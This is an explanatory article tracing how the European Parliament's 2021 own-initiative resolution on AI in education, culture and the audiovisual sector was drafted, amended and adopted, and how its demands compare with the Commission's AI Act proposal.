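# The European Parliament's 2021 report on artificial intelligence in education, culture and the audiovisual sector: how it was drafted and adopted

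## Why the culture committee took up AI, and what the first draft said (early 2020 to July 2020)

On 19 May 2021, the full European Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution on artificial intelligence in education, culture and the audiovisual sector. It set out what members wanted the European Commission and the EU's member states to do about AI in schools, museums, the arts, film, television and online media. Sabine Verheyen, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), drafted it for the Committee on Culture and Education (CULT), which she chaired. The final vote was 623 to 12, with 61 abstentions, according to Parltrack, which archives the Parliament's procedural records.

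Verheyen's draft of July 2020 had 19 paragraphs, and the text had grown to 96 by the time CULT sent it to the plenary in April 2021 as the European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in education, culture and the audiovisual sector* (2021).

### How an own-initiative report works

Much of a parliamentary committee's work is responding to draft laws from the Commission. For an own-initiative report, a committee instead chooses a subject within its remit. Under the European Parliament's current rules of procedure (2025), only the Conference of Presidents, made up of the Parliament's president and the leaders of the political groups, can authorise such a report. The same requirement applied in 2020, under Rule 54.

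The committee then appoints a rapporteur, the member who drafts the text and steers it to a vote. Each of the other political groups can name a shadow rapporteur to follow the file and negotiate on its behalf. Verheyen's report had six, including the Spanish social democrat Ibán García del Blanco and Marcel Kolaja of the Greens. Members propose amendments, the committee votes, and if the text passes, it goes to the plenary, which can adopt it as a resolution.

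Other committees with a stake in the subject send the lead committee an opinion. Four did so here.

| Committee | Rapporteur for the opinion | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Civil liberties, justice and home affairs (LIBE) | Ondřej Kovařík | Renew Europe |
| Internal market and consumer protection (IMCO) | Kim van Sparrentak | Greens/EFA |
| Legal affairs (JURI) | Angel Dzhambazki | European Conservatives and Reformists |
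| Women's rights and gender equality (FEMM) | Maria da Graça Carvalho | EPP |

LIBE was an associated committee under Rule 57, which gave it a stronger position than a committee giving an ordinary opinion, whose suggestions the lead committee can reject. An associated committee and the lead committee agree the timetable jointly, and their rapporteurs work towards a common text. The lead committee must also accept, without a vote, any of the associated committee's amendments that fall within that committee's exclusive competence. This mattered for a report on AI in schools because LIBE is responsible for data protection and fundamental rights.

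These procedures do not produce law. With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose EU legislation, and a resolution of this kind imposes no duty on the Commission, governments or companies. The Parliament can go further under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and formally request a legislative proposal, by a majority of all its members rather than of those voting. The Commission must then give reasons if it declines. Verheyen's report was based on Rule 54 alone, so it was not such a request.

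### The setting in early 2020

On 19 February 2020 the Commission published its White Paper on artificial intelligence, a policy paper that announced future regulation and invited comments. The Commission wanted to regulate AI according to risk. An application would normally count as high-risk if it was used in a sector where significant risks typically arise (the examples were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector) and the particular use was likely to create such risks. A few uses, such as recruitment and remote biometric identification, would count as high-risk in any sector. High-risk systems would have to meet binding requirements on training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. The White Paper did not include schools or universities among its example sectors.

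Several parliamentary committees were writing about AI in the same months. JURI was preparing reports on ethics, civil liability and intellectual property, and LIBE was preparing one on criminal law.

CULT's report on AI covers education, culture and the audiovisual sector because these are the committee's policy areas. The European Parliament's *CULT Activity Report 2019-2024* lists its responsibilities as the cultural aspects of the Union, education policy and audiovisual policy. Verheyen chaired the committee for the whole 2019-2024 term, so she both drafted the text and presided over the committee that would amend it. She was open to AI but cautious about it. Shortly before the plenary vote, she said in the EPP Group's *Regulated AI is the future of education and culture* that AI "is a good servant but a bad master".

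### Three expert papers

To prepare the file, CULT commissioned three papers through one of the Parliament's in-house research departments. All three came out in May 2020. Verheyen clearly used them in her draft, in places almost word for word, but did not cite them. Other members later added citations to two of them by amendment.

*The Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Cultural and Creative Sectors* (Caramiaux, 2020) drew on interviews and published reports. Caramiaux found AI at every stage from creation to consumption. Software was taking over services that people used to perform, such as writing the routine news stories that *Le Monde* bought from an outside firm. Cheap tools were also freeing individual artists from dependence on specialists, such as the studios that master music recordings, though skills might be lost as a result. He found copyright law unsettled. In the UK, the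 author of a computer-generated work is the person who made the arrangements for it, while German law protects only an author's own intellectual creation. He recommended new exclusive rights on datasets. He also criticised the large streaming and search platforms, whose criteria for recommending a work were "neither transparent nor auditable", and thought it unrealistic to expect them to regulate themselves.

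Most of what Verheyen wrote about culture comes from this briefing. Caramiaux's remark that culture plays a central role in the use of AI at scale became a recital, one of the lettered clauses that give reasons for the demands in the numbered paragraphs. His points on opening up museum datasets and on linguistic diversity also became recitals, and his calls for shared good practice, a coherent European vision and critical public debate became paragraphs. Where he had complained that many recent policy papers left the cultural sectors out of their priorities, Verheyen specifically regretted their absence from the Commission's White Paper. She left out his finding on copyright.

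*The use of Artificial Intelligence in the Audiovisual Sector* (Rehm, 2020) reports a survey of ten mostly open questions. Rehm sent it to 85 contacts at 73 organisations on 6 March 2020, as the pandemic was reaching Europe, and gave them three working days to reply. About two thirds of these contacts came from his own address book. He received 22 replies, half of them from Germany and eight from companies that sell technology or related services. Rehm called the survey's aim exploratory. Nearly all the respondents reported already using AI, above all for indexing footage, subtitling and translation. They wanted more training data and better language technology for Europe's smaller languages. Most suggested an ethical framework that would foster cultural and linguistic diversity and guard against the misuse of AI for false news, and many saw manipulated video as an imminent danger.

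Verheyen kept the ethical framework and the alarm about disinformation but left out Rehm's four recommendations: to support long-term European platforms, strengthen European AI and language-technology firms, back a European "digital public space" and commission a deeper study of the sector.

*The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in education* (Tuomi, 2020) is the most sceptical of the three papers. Tuomi wrote that developers had built many AI systems for teaching, but that few had clear scientific evidence of an effect on learning. The exceptions were in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where intelligent tutoring systems (programs that model what a student knows and steer the student towards a goal) had improved results. Even there, the outcome depended on how teachers used the systems, so he recommended designing them with teachers. He saw promise in special needs education,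 citing a Swedish product that screens children for dyslexia by tracking their eye movements. He also proposed an EU "clearing house" to help teachers and policy-makers judge new products, similar to an American one that collects evidence on what works. He ended by warning that wide use of systems trained on historical data might limit human development, because learning makes people into something they were not before, and such systems have trouble with that kind of change.

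Verheyen's draft included co-design, the promise for special needs and the sentence about teachers. It left out the point that evidence was thin, the clearing house and the closing warning, although a milder version of the warning reached the committee report as a recital. Verheyen also departed from her expert's view on one point. Tuomi doubted that formal education in AI-specific skills would produce competences that stayed relevant, because the technology changes so fast, but she encouraged member states to set up dedicated courses for AI developers.

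### The draft of 30 July 2020

The German version of the draft, the European Parliament's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Bildung, der Kultur und dem audiovisuellen Bereich* (2020), is twelve pages long, including a five-page explanatory statement. In the draft, Verheyen cited only Article 167 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which concerns culture. The committee report cites Articles 165 and 166, on education and vocational training, which the draft leaves out.

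In the 11 recitals, Verheyen wrote that AI was spreading quickly through these sectors, that it needed good data, fast networks and skilled people, and that it raised concerns about how organisations collect and use data. She also wrote that AI can improve teaching and widen access to education. In the last recital, she described AI-generated fakes as growing exponentially and as an immediate threat to democracy.

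Two general paragraphs follow. The first is about data quality, because outdated or incomplete data can lead to wrong predictions and therefore discrimination. In the second, Verheyen called for attention to ethical and legal questions such as algorithmic transparency and data ownership.

The draft's four paragraphs on education are all about people and skills. Verheyen asked the Commission to make AI skills a main priority of its next Digital Education Action Plan, the EU's programme for digital schooling. She wanted programmers to involve teachers in design, teachers to receive training, and member states to add AI to what their institutions teach.

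The four on cultural heritage are almost entirely optimistic. AI can monitor historic sites threatened by climate change, disasters and war, help museums build 3D models, and track illicit trade in cultural objects. The three on the cultural and creative sectors contain the complaint about the White Paper, a call for member states to give culture more weight in their national AI strategies, and a call to support critical public debate while raising awareness of AI's benefits.

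Verheyen came closest to a regulatory position in the audiovisual part. She wrote that media services and video-sharing platforms should not design their algorithms to favour certain works by limiting "personalised" suggestions to the most popular titles for advertising or profit. She tied this to Article 13 of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, the EU's law on television and video on demand, which obliges on-demand services to give prominence to European works. None of Rehm's respondents had mentioned that directive, but Verheyen had been one of the Parliament's two rapporteurs for its 2018 revision. In a third paragraph, she proposed a clear ethical framework for AI in the media, which should also be used against disinformation. In the next two, on deepfakes (realistic fake images or video made with AI), she noted that detection was getting harder and called for research and investment.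 The nineteenth paragraph instructs the Parliament's president to forward the text.

Eleven of the nineteen paragraphs open with the verb *betont* ("stresses"). Only four contain requests to the Commission or the member states, and none of these requests is for legislation.

The draft also had notable gaps. Verheyen did not call for education to count as high-risk under the Commission's planned rules, although Parltrack's record shows that IMCO members were already debating a draft opinion with that demand in April. She wrote no paragraph on copyright, perhaps because JURI was busy with its own report on intellectual property. The draft did not address women, gender equality, facial recognition or any other biometric identification. It mentioned targeted advertising only once, as a motive for skewed recommendations, and did not propose restricting it. It did not mention the General Data Protection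 Regulation, the EU's privacy law, in its recitals or paragraphs.

### The explanatory statement

A rapporteur attaches an explanatory statement in a personal capacity, and the committee does not vote on it. Verheyen's statement opens with Alan Turing's prediction that by the end of the century people would speak of thinking machines without expecting to be contradicted (she dated it to 1947, but it comes from a 1950 paper). Soon after, she explains that she wrote the report because people rarely discussed how AI would affect education, culture and the audiovisual sector, and the effects were largely unknown.

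She argued that personalised learning is the cornerstone of AI in schools and requires large amounts of personal data. Schools and developers lacked access to such data on students, she wrote, and this was likely to prevent AI from succeeding in education. She concluded that the data must be collected and used securely and transparently, with learners' privacy protected. She thus treated privacy as a condition for getting access to the data. The committee report gives much more prominence to protecting pupils' data, but it also reprints the July statement, so it contains both views.

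She thought machines were unlikely to replace teachers soon, but expected that teachers' role would have to be redefined. Fewer than 40 per cent of teachers in the Union had been taught during their initial training how to use digital technology in class, and 42 per cent of the population lacked basic digital skills.

The heritage passage names one project, Time Machine, which aims to use AI to turn historical records in archives and museums into usable data. Caramiaux had described the same project. Its organisers were delighted and published extracts from the draft in English, commenting that one recital was "putting our Time Machine initiative in a nutshell".

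Verheyen went further on recommendation algorithms in her explanatory statement than in the draft resolution. She repeated Caramiaux's criticism of the platforms almost word for word and called for a clear legal framework for transparent, accountable and inclusive algorithms. The corresponding paragraph of the draft resolution mentions only an ethical framework. She also proposed an AI observatory to examine new developments on the basis of evidence and to deal with the auditing and accountability of AI in the cultural sectors. Caramiaux had reported a similar idea from a seminar sponsored by the Council of Europe, whose participants wanted an observatory to watch over human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Verheyen narrowed the idea to culture and included it only in the explanatory statement, so the committee could not vote on an observatory unless another member proposed one.

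## How other groups and committees rewrote the draft (April 2020 to early 2021)

By 9 October 2020, other members had tabled 252 amendments to Verheyen's draft, though none took up her idea of an observatory. Four other committees contributed opinions. The text that the European Parliament published as CULT's report has 40 recitals, up from 11 in her draft, and 96 paragraphs, up from 19. The general part grew most, from two paragraphs to 29. The part on education grew from four to 20, the part on the cultural and creative sectors from three to 19, and the part on cultural heritage from four to eight.

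The negotiators put together most of the new paragraphs from amendments and from passages in the opinions, often copying them almost word for word. As a result, many of the demands can be traced to the people who first wrote them, and some contradict each other.

### What the political groups wanted

The European Parliament's *L’intelligence artificielle dans les domaines de l’éducation, de la culture* (2020) contains all 252 amendments with the names of the members who tabled them. Sorted by political group, they come out like this:

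| Group | Shadow rapporteur | Amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Socialists and Democrats (S&D) | Ibán García del Blanco | 107 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | Dace Melbārde | 50 |
| Renew Europe (liberals) | Irena Joveva | 38 |
| Identity and Democracy (ID, nationalist right) | Christine Anderson | 27 |
| Greens/EFA | Marcel Kolaja | 12 |
| EPP | None, as Verheyen's own group | 11 |
| GUE/NGL (the left) | Martina Michels | 7 |

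García del Blanco and his S&D colleagues wanted ethics and fundamental rights at the front of the text. They wrote the recital listing transparency, explainability, fairness, accountability and responsibility as guiding principles, and the paragraph that calls education, culture and the audiovisual sector sensitive areas for AI. In many places they changed Verheyen's "use" of AI to "development, deployment and use", which now appears throughout the report. They asked CULT to delete Verheyen's paragraph on ethical and legal questions, presumably because they were also asking for a regulation on ethical principles, but CULT kept the paragraph and made it longer.

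Melbārde thought the draft understated the benefits of AI. She tabled 43 amendments on her own, and CULT used many of them with qualifications. It changed her statement that AI will raise labour productivity and speed up economic growth to say that "ethical AI is likely to" do so. Her complaint that public investment in AI lagged far behind that of other major economies became a recital. CULT left out her claim that the benefits of innovation have always far outweighed the risks of misuse, and her argument that personalised recommendations existed long before AI and did not deserve special scrutiny.

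Three of Melbārde's recitals on schools went in with little change. They say that AI has brought progress in subjects such as languages and mathematics, has made teachers more effective, and could reduce drop-out rates. She cited no evidence for these claims, and Tuomi, the committee's own expert, had found clear evidence of learning gains for only a few kinds of system.

Kolaja tabled only 12 amendments, but several influenced the text. He wrote the recital warning that the wrong use of data-driven AI may hinder human and social development, a milder version of Tuomi's closing warning. He also wrote the paragraph saying that technology bought with public money for education should be open source. In another amendment, he argued that free and open solutions best met the tests of trustworthiness and public control. CULT reduced this to a mention of their "advantages".

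Joveva's group dealt mostly with skills and equal access. Its members added the Treaty articles on education that Verheyen had left out, and proposed using AI to predict tourist flows in overcrowded cities. Michels got a recital on computational linguistics into the text, but not her proposal that schools, libraries, museums and archives should plan for long-term cooperation with in-house computer specialists.

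Anderson objected to the focus on AI and proposed replacing the term with "digitalisation" in the first recital, with "algorithms" in the second, with "software" in the recital on deepfakes and with "information technology" in the paragraphs on schools. She also wanted national action where Verheyen had proposed action at Union level, and asked CULT to delete the paragraphs on a common European vision for culture and on the prominence of European works. None of these changes reached the committee report. CULT also ignored a request from Gilbert Collard and Catherine Griset, two French members of her group, that schools concentrate on spelling, grammar, algebra and history before teaching programming languages and AI.

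Verheyen also tabled four amendments to her own draft with her EPP colleague Tomasz Frankowski, mainly to extend her concerns about recommendation algorithms to music streaming and artists' earnings. All four are in the report.

### Teachers, copyright and deepfake labels

The strongest rules on teachers came from S&D. Parltrack's *Activities of Ibán García del Blanco related to 2020/2017(INI)* gives the English wording. In amendment 121, García del Blanco and his colleagues wrote that teachers must control and supervise any use of AI with pupils and students, and that an AI system must not take a final decision affecting educational opportunities, such as a student's final evaluation, "without full human supervision". Both rules are in paragraph 43 with minor edits. Two further S&D amendments, on teachers' many roles and the value of in-person teaching in early childhood, became paragraph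 34, where members insist that AI must not replace teachers. Collard and Griset, from the nationalist right, had asked for the same thing.

Verheyen had written that the benefits of AI for learning depend not on AI itself but on how teachers use it. S&D wanted to replace that sentence. Joveva's group and Melbārde each wanted to add "only", and CULT did, so under paragraph 35 the benefits depend "not only on AI itself" but also on teachers. Kolaja had put a claim close to Verheyen's into a recital, so the report contains both versions.

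Verheyen's draft had left out copyright. Eight EPP members led by Michaela Šojdrová asked the Commission and the member states to address AI-generated content and the problems it raises for authorship and copyright infringement. That request opens paragraph 65. Most of the other copyright paragraphs came from JURI.

In amendment 245, two Dutch S&D members, Paul Tang and Lara Wolters, asked the Commission to require every deepfake to state that it is not real footage, and to strictly limit the use of deepfakes in elections. Verheyen had only welcomed new detection tools and called for investment. CULT accepted the amendment and extended it to any other realistic synthetic video. Melbārde had proposed making social media platforms do the labelling, but paragraph 92 does not specify who must do it. Petra Kammerevert, a German S&D member, separately called for clear labels on texts written by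 AI. She also turned Verheyen's suggestion of an ethical framework for AI in the media into a request to the Commission.

### The four opinions

Members of IMCO tabled their 120 amendments to a six-paragraph draft opinion by Kim van Sparrentak on 15 April 2020. Verheyen's draft came three and a half months later, so they could not react to the lead committee's text the way an opinion committee normally does. By Parltrack's count, members tabled 583 amendments on this file across all the committees, more than half of them outside CULT.

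All four opinions passed, by 59 votes to 7 in LIBE, 34 to 3 in IMCO, 22 to 2 in JURI and 28 to 3 in FEMM, with between one and four abstentions in each. These totals come from counting the names in the roll calls.

LIBE, under Ondřej Kovařík, supplied most of the paragraphs on rights and remedies, including those on independent audits of AI systems and a right of appeal against automated decisions by public authorities. Two of its passages went into the report almost unchanged. In paragraph 45, members recommend a ban on automated biometric identification, such as facial recognition, on educational and cultural premises "unless its use is allowed by law". Under that exception, a government that wanted facial recognition in its schools could pass a law permitting it. In paragraph 18, members call for strict limits on advertising that targets people using their personal data, starting with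 a ban on behavioural advertising that follows them across platforms. This applies to online advertising in general, not specifically to schools or museums.

Tang was the S&D shadow for LIBE's opinion, and he and Wolters also tabled both passages as amendments in CULT, so CULT received each passage twice. LIBE's special status as an associated committee may also have helped, but the documents do not show whether anyone relied on it.

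CULT adopted some of LIBE's suggestions but dropped a warning about discrimination by AI tools used for school admissions and a proposal that platforms should let users see content in a neutral order.

Van Sparrentak's draft opinion for IMCO called for a ban on "generalised moderation and automated content filters" because automated removal of illegal content was unreliable. The final opinion dropped the ban. It still called the tools unreliable and warned that they could remove lawful content, but beyond that it only recalled that EU law does not allow a general duty to monitor what users post. CULT kept the reminder about monitoring in paragraph 79 but left out the criticism of the tools. Some of the original concern returned in paragraph 78, which came from LIBE. That paragraph says that algorithms should only flag content and that a person should be involved, because AI cannot reliably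 tell legal from illegal material.

IMCO also rejected more radical ideas. One amendment asked the Commission to limit AI that learners might encounter to higher education and research. Neither IMCO's final opinion nor CULT's report contains anything similar.

JURI's opinion, by Angel Dzhambazki, has 38 paragraphs and is the main source for the report's text on copyright. CULT took from it requests to clarify when developers may use protected works as input, to improve data on who owns which rights, and to study the effect of AI on authors' pay. JURI thought image recognition software could greatly improve teaching and wanted recognition software used only for educational purposes, never to control access to buildings. That position was hard to reconcile with LIBE's ban, and CULT sided with LIBE. JURI also wanted to prioritise safeguarding jobs threatened by automation, but paragraph 41 of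 the report instead prioritises tailoring skills to the future job market.

FEMM's contribution is the easiest to see because CULT inserted it in blocks. Recitals E to K come from the opinion by Maria da Graça Carvalho, as do paragraphs 8 to 15, which follow the order of her text. These passages cover gender-disaggregated data, diverse development teams, training to recognise discrimination, and the use of "genderless images of AI and robots" in education and culture. CULT left out the measures that involved public money or new laws, such as steering public contracts and funds towards companies with gender balance and passing specific legislation against cyberviolence.

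### High-risk status for education

Under the White Paper, whether an AI application counted as high-risk normally depended on both its sector and its use. Verheyen had not asked the Commission to add education to the risky sectors. Several others did, but their requests differed.

| Text | What its drafters wanted |
|---|---|
| IMCO draft opinion, by April 2020 | Include the education sector in the high-risk rules |
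| IMCO final opinion | Include certain applications, such as those tied to certification or using sensitive personal data |
| LIBE opinion | Include the sector, limited to areas posing significant risks |
| FEMM opinion | Include education |
| S&D amendment 38 | Treat AI technologies in education as high-risk |
| Kolaja's amendment 101 | Extend the high-risk rules to education |
| CULT report, recital R | AI in education should count as high-risk |
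| CULT report, paragraph 12 | Include education |
| CULT report, paragraph 42 | Assess whether to include AI applications in education |

S&D made the simplest argument, that education is a fundamental right and AI used in it should therefore meet stricter requirements on safety, transparency, fairness and accountability. Kolaja's argument was that badly deployed systems could harm equal opportunities, careers and quality of life. LIBE and IMCO were closer to the White Paper. They accepted that education was a risky sector but wanted the strict rules to apply only to some uses within it, so a scheduling tool and an exam-grading system would presumably be classed differently.

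Recital R is S&D's amendment 38 with light editing. Paragraph 12 is FEMM's text, word for word, but FEMM had drawn on Van Sparrentak's first draft for IMCO. The reasons in the paragraph (education's contribution to the public good and the sensitivity of learners' data) are the ones she gave there, and its second half comes from another paragraph of that draft. The copying left a reference unexplained. Paragraph 12 includes a call for "this deployment" to involve educators and learners, but no deployment has been mentioned. In Van Sparrentak's draft, the phrase referred to a Commission plan for public bodies to deploy AI rapidly.

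The broad demand that IMCO had narrowed came back through another committee. It is not clear who carried it over. It could have been Carvalho, who sat in IMCO as a substitute and abstained on its final opinion, or Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques, who was a full member of IMCO and the S&D shadow for FEMM's opinion.

Paragraph 42 looks like the negotiated version. It combines S&D's list of stricter requirements with IMCO's reasons and its request for a review of training data, but it replaces the demand with a call for the Commission to assess the level of risk and determine whether AI applications in education belong under the high-risk rules at all. LIBE's wording is missing entirely. CULT used the first half of that LIBE paragraph, on fundamental rights, for its own paragraph 2 and cut the second half, on high risk.

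These positions are hard to reconcile. "Including education" might mean only adding it to the list of risky sectors, with each use still to be tested, which would make paragraph 12 less sweeping than recital R. But paragraph 42 leaves even the inclusion open, so the Commission could carry out the assessment, decide against including education, and comply with one paragraph while refusing the other. Most likely, nobody compared the two paragraphs, since paragraph 12 arrived in a block of eight from FEMM, in the general part, while paragraph 42 sits thirty paragraphs later under education. Members may instead have left both in on purpose so that each side could point to its own sentence. Either way, the Commission, which was then preparing its proposal for the AI Act, received no clear request.

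### Deepfakes and legal personality

Recital AN, on deepfakes, combines the work of four groups. It keeps Verheyen's original statement that deepfakes are growing exponentially and are an imminent threat to democracy. Joveva's group added that AI is also an invaluable tool for identifying them, and S&D added that there is no legal framework. Melbārde added that most deepfakes are easy to spot and that detection tools generally work. She had also wanted to say only that deepfakes *can* be a threat, which would have made her version coherent, but CULT kept Verheyen's stronger wording.

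In the explanatory statement attached to the same report, Verheyen writes that "humans cannot distinguish deepfakes from authentic content". In paragraph 91, members warn only that detection may become increasingly difficult. The committee voted on that paragraph but not on the explanatory statement, so it did not strictly contradict itself.

The other muddle comes from JURI's opinion. In paragraph 9, the committee considered it inappropriate to give AI technologies legal personality, which is the capacity to hold rights and duties that people have and companies can have. In paragraph 34, it asked the Commission for an in-depth assessment of the "possible legal personality of AI-produced content". Even if one distinguishes the system from what it produces, it is difficult to see what it would mean for a song to hold rights and duties. JURI's members were probably thinking of authorship or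 ownership. CULT copied the request for a study into paragraph 74 but left out the objection, so its report treats legal personality as an open question.

Two neighbouring paragraphs, also from JURI, show a similar tension. In paragraph 70, members tie the originality of a work to its author's personality, but in paragraph 71 they ask for protection of AI-generated works to be considered, in order to encourage "this form of creativity".

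### From amendments to a vote

CULT voted in March 2021, five months after the amendments. Neither the European Parliament's amendment file nor the committee report gives a reason for the gap. The negotiators updated parts of the text during those months but missed others. JURI had welcomed an "ongoing" study on AI and intellectual property, and in paragraph 61 CULT's members welcome it as a Commission report of November 2020. But in paragraph 73 they still call for the Commission's forthcoming action plan on intellectual property to deal with AI, although the Commission had also published that plan in November.

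## The committee vote, the AI Act proposal and the plenary vote (March to May 2021)

CULT voted on the negotiated text over two days. On Monday 15 March 2021, between 17.00 and 18.30, members voted on the amendments by marking a printed list and emailing it in, according to the committee's minutes (European Parliament, *Zapisnik seje 15. marca 2021*, 2021). They had the results on the morning of Tuesday 16 March, and the final vote on the whole text closed at 13.00 that day.

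The minutes record 403 amendments, of which the committee adopted 151. CULT members had tabled 252, so the other 151 presumably came from the four opinions and from compromises that the negotiators had drafted since October. The two figures of 151 may match by coincidence or because of how the secretariat counted.

The text passed by 25 votes to none, with four abstentions:

| Group | In favour | Abstained |
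|---|---|---|
| EPP | 8 | 0 |
| S&D | 7 | 0 |
| Renew Europe | 4 | 0 |
| Greens/EFA | 2 | 0 |
| The Left (formerly GUE/NGL) | 1 | 0 |
| Non-attached | 1 | 0 |
| ECR | 1 (Dace Melbārde) | 2 (Ryszard Legutko, Andrey Slabakov) |
| ID | 1 (Gilbert Collard) | 2 (Christine Anderson, Gianantonio Da Re) |

The two groups on the right therefore split. Melbārde had good reason to vote in favour, since CULT had used many of her amendments. Collard had less reason, although the report includes a point he had insisted on, that AI must not replace teachers. Anderson, the shadow rapporteur for ID, had wanted to replace the term "AI" in several places and abstained. Three of the other shadow rapporteurs voted in favour. The remaining two, Ibán García del Blanco and Martina Michels, attended as substitutes but do not appear in the roll call.

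The minutes give no reasons for the abstentions. At the same meeting, all four abstainers voted for Verheyen's opinion for IMCO on AI and consumers, which passed 29 to 0, so they were not refusing to back her or every text on AI. The passages on gender may explain the abstentions. Anderson had also abstained on FEMM's opinion, and Angel Dzhambazki, who belonged to the same Bulgarian party as Slabakov, complained about those passages at some length in the plenary debate.

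The European Parliament's press officers announced the result in a release headlined *AI technologies must prevent discrimination and protect diversity*. They highlighted unbiased training data, an ethical framework for media algorithms, and teachers' control over decisions that affect students' futures. They did not mention high-risk status for education, the ban on facial recognition, the limits on targeted advertising or the labelling of deepfakes, which were the demands most likely to lead to a dispute with the Commission or with companies. They also quoted the committee's warning that AI in its three sectors could affect "the backbone of fundamental rights". The tabled version has "cornerstones" instead, so someone evidently revised the English after the vote.

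### The Commission's proposal of 21 April

In March, the press officers had expected both the plenary vote and the Commission's legislation in April. CULT tabled its report on 19 April. The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act, COM(2021) 206, on 21 April, the date IEU Monitoring gives for the announcement. The plenary did not vote until 19 May, four weeks after the proposal.

The committee had settled its position five weeks before the Commission published its proposal, but the full Parliament had not yet voted. A plenary vote in early April would have put Parliament's position on record first, but it probably would not have changed the proposal, because the Commission was by then close to finishing it. The Commission's internal scrutiny board had approved the impact assessment on 21 March, five days after the committee vote.

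The resolution and the AI Act proposal still overlap a good deal. The proposal was a draft law for the whole economy that would ban a few uses of AI, place strict duties on high-risk systems and require some others to be disclosed. Most of the relevant demands in the resolution can be compared with one of these three measures.

The Commission's proposal replaced the White Paper's two-part test of sector and use with a list of particular uses in eight areas, set out in Annex III. The third area, education and vocational training, covered systems used to decide who gets into an institution or which one they are assigned to, and systems used to assess students, including in the tests commonly required for admission. The Commission listed these uses because, it said, such systems can determine the course of a person's education and career, and so their ability to earn a living.

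The Parliament had worded its demand in three ways, and the proposal met some better than others. Under recital R, all AI in education should count as high-risk, and the proposal fell well short of that. A timetabling program or a tool for translating lessons would have faced no special duties, though the position of a tutoring program that scores pupils as they work is less clear. In paragraph 12, the Parliament asks the Commission to "include education", which the proposal did if having education on the list is enough. In paragraph 42, it only asks the Commission to assess the risks and decide, which is roughly what the Commission had done.

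The Commission went further than the Parliament on admissions. The resolution does not mention them, because CULT had cut LIBE's warning about them.

**Biometric identification.** The proposal fell far short of the ban for educational and cultural premises in paragraph 45. The Commission proposed to ban only live remote identification by law enforcement in publicly accessible places, with exceptions for finding missing children, preventing imminent threats such as terrorist attacks, and tracing suspects in serious crimes. Other remote biometric identification would be high-risk but legal. A school could therefore have installed facial recognition if the system met the requirements for high-risk systems and the school complied with data protection law. That law was already an obstacle. In 2019 Sweden's data protection regulator fined a municipality for using facial recognition to record pupils'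 attendance.

The Parliament's report and the Commission's proposal matched most closely on deepfakes. Paragraph 92 of the report leaves open who must label them. The Commission placed the duty on whoever uses the AI system to make the content, and it covered still images and sound as well as video. But members had asked for labels on all such material, and the Commission made exceptions for criminal investigations and for cases where freedom of expression or of the arts required it. It also excluded people using AI for private, non-professional purposes, so someone who made a fake video of a politician as a hobby would not have had to label it. The Commission did not propose the special limits on deepfakes in elections that the Parliament had wanted.

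The AI Act proposal had no rules specifically for recommendation algorithms. The Commission had dealt with them four months earlier in its proposal for the Digital Services Act, which would require very large online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommendations and offer at least one option not based on profiling. That option came close to the right to opt out in paragraph 77 of the report. But the Digital Services Act proposal was written for platforms that host other people's content, so it would largely not have covered subscription film and music services, one of Verheyen's main concerns. Neither proposal included the indicators of cultural diversity that members call for in paragraph 80.

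Culture and media are not among the eight high-risk areas listed in Annex III of the proposal. A museum would have had to meet the requirements for high-risk systems if it used AI to sort job applicants, but not for any use of AI with its collection. The proposal also has no rules on copyright in training material or the ownership of AI-generated works, two subjects that take up much of the resolution's part on the cultural and creative sectors.

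Several smaller demands can be set beside the proposal more briefly:

| Demand in the resolution | Commission proposal |
|---|---|
| General rules for AI, with added rules for sectors such as audiovisual media (paragraph 23) | General rules only |
| Review of training data for bias (paragraph 42) | Required for high-risk systems |
| Full human supervision of decisions such as final grades (paragraph 43) | High-risk systems must allow a person to override them |
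| Regular independent audits (paragraph 27) | Suppliers of high-risk education systems check their own compliance |
| Right of appeal against automated decisions by public authorities (paragraph 17) | No new right for individuals |
| Ban on behavioural advertising across platforms (paragraph 18) | No such ban |
| Labels on AI-written texts (paragraph 94) | Disclosure rule for deepfakes leaves out text |

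The proposal was strongest on the properties members had wanted AI systems to have, such as good data and human control. It offered much less to the people affected by those systems, and very little on culture.

### Did the committee influence the proposal?

The Commission knew about CULT's draft report, but it is unclear whether the report explains the matches on grading and deepfakes. The memorandum introducing the proposal mentions 2021 resolutions on AI in criminal matters and on AI in education, culture and the audiovisual sector. The plenary had not yet adopted either, and in the footnote the Commission correctly calls Verheyen's text a draft report. In the same footnote, it responds to the draft by pointing to the Digital Education Action Plan and its planned ethical guidelines, without mentioning the high-risk list.

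García del Blanco's report on the ethics of AI, which the plenary had adopted in October 2020, is a more likely source of the education entry in Annex III than CULT's report. It was a formal request for legislation under Article 225, to which the Commission was obliged to respond, and it included a draft regulation. The annex to that draft listed education as a high-risk sector and the "grading and assessment of students" as a high-risk use. That wording is much closer to Annex III than anything in CULT's report.

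Even this earlier resolution may not have been decisive. More than 1,200 organisations and individuals had answered the consultation on the White Paper. In August 2020 the British government had caused a public scandal by letting an algorithm adjust school-leaving grades, and officials could have learned from the news coverage that automated grading was risky. Showing that CULT's text made a difference would require evidence that the Commission changed its drafts after receiving it, and neither the resolution nor the published proposal contains that evidence.

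### The debate on 18 May

The plenary debated the report in Brussels on Tuesday 18 May, as the last debate of the day. According to the verbatim record, the European Parliament's *Az ülések szó szerinti jegyzőkönyve* (2021), the sitting closed at 23.31. The speakers were Mariya Gabriel, the commissioner responsible for education and culture, and fifteen members, none of whom spoke for ID.

Much of Verheyen's speech repeated the March press release, including her quotation about having fought for decades for inclusion and cultural diversity. But she added that she thought it wrong to classify education in general as a high-risk sector, because AI could be used there in many ways, some risky and others much less so. She said regulators should base the rules for each use on its actual risk.

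This position was reasonable and close to the one the Commission had taken in April, though she did not say so. It also contradicted recital R of the report she was presenting. García del Blanco then said that education must be treated as a high-risk sector. Michels told the plenary that the report asked the Commission to *examine* whether to recognise education as high-risk, which is accurate for paragraph 42 but not for the other two passages. All three supported the report, and each could find a sentence in it to justify what they said. The debate shows that the contradiction in the report was convenient, but it does not prove that the negotiators had left it in deliberately.

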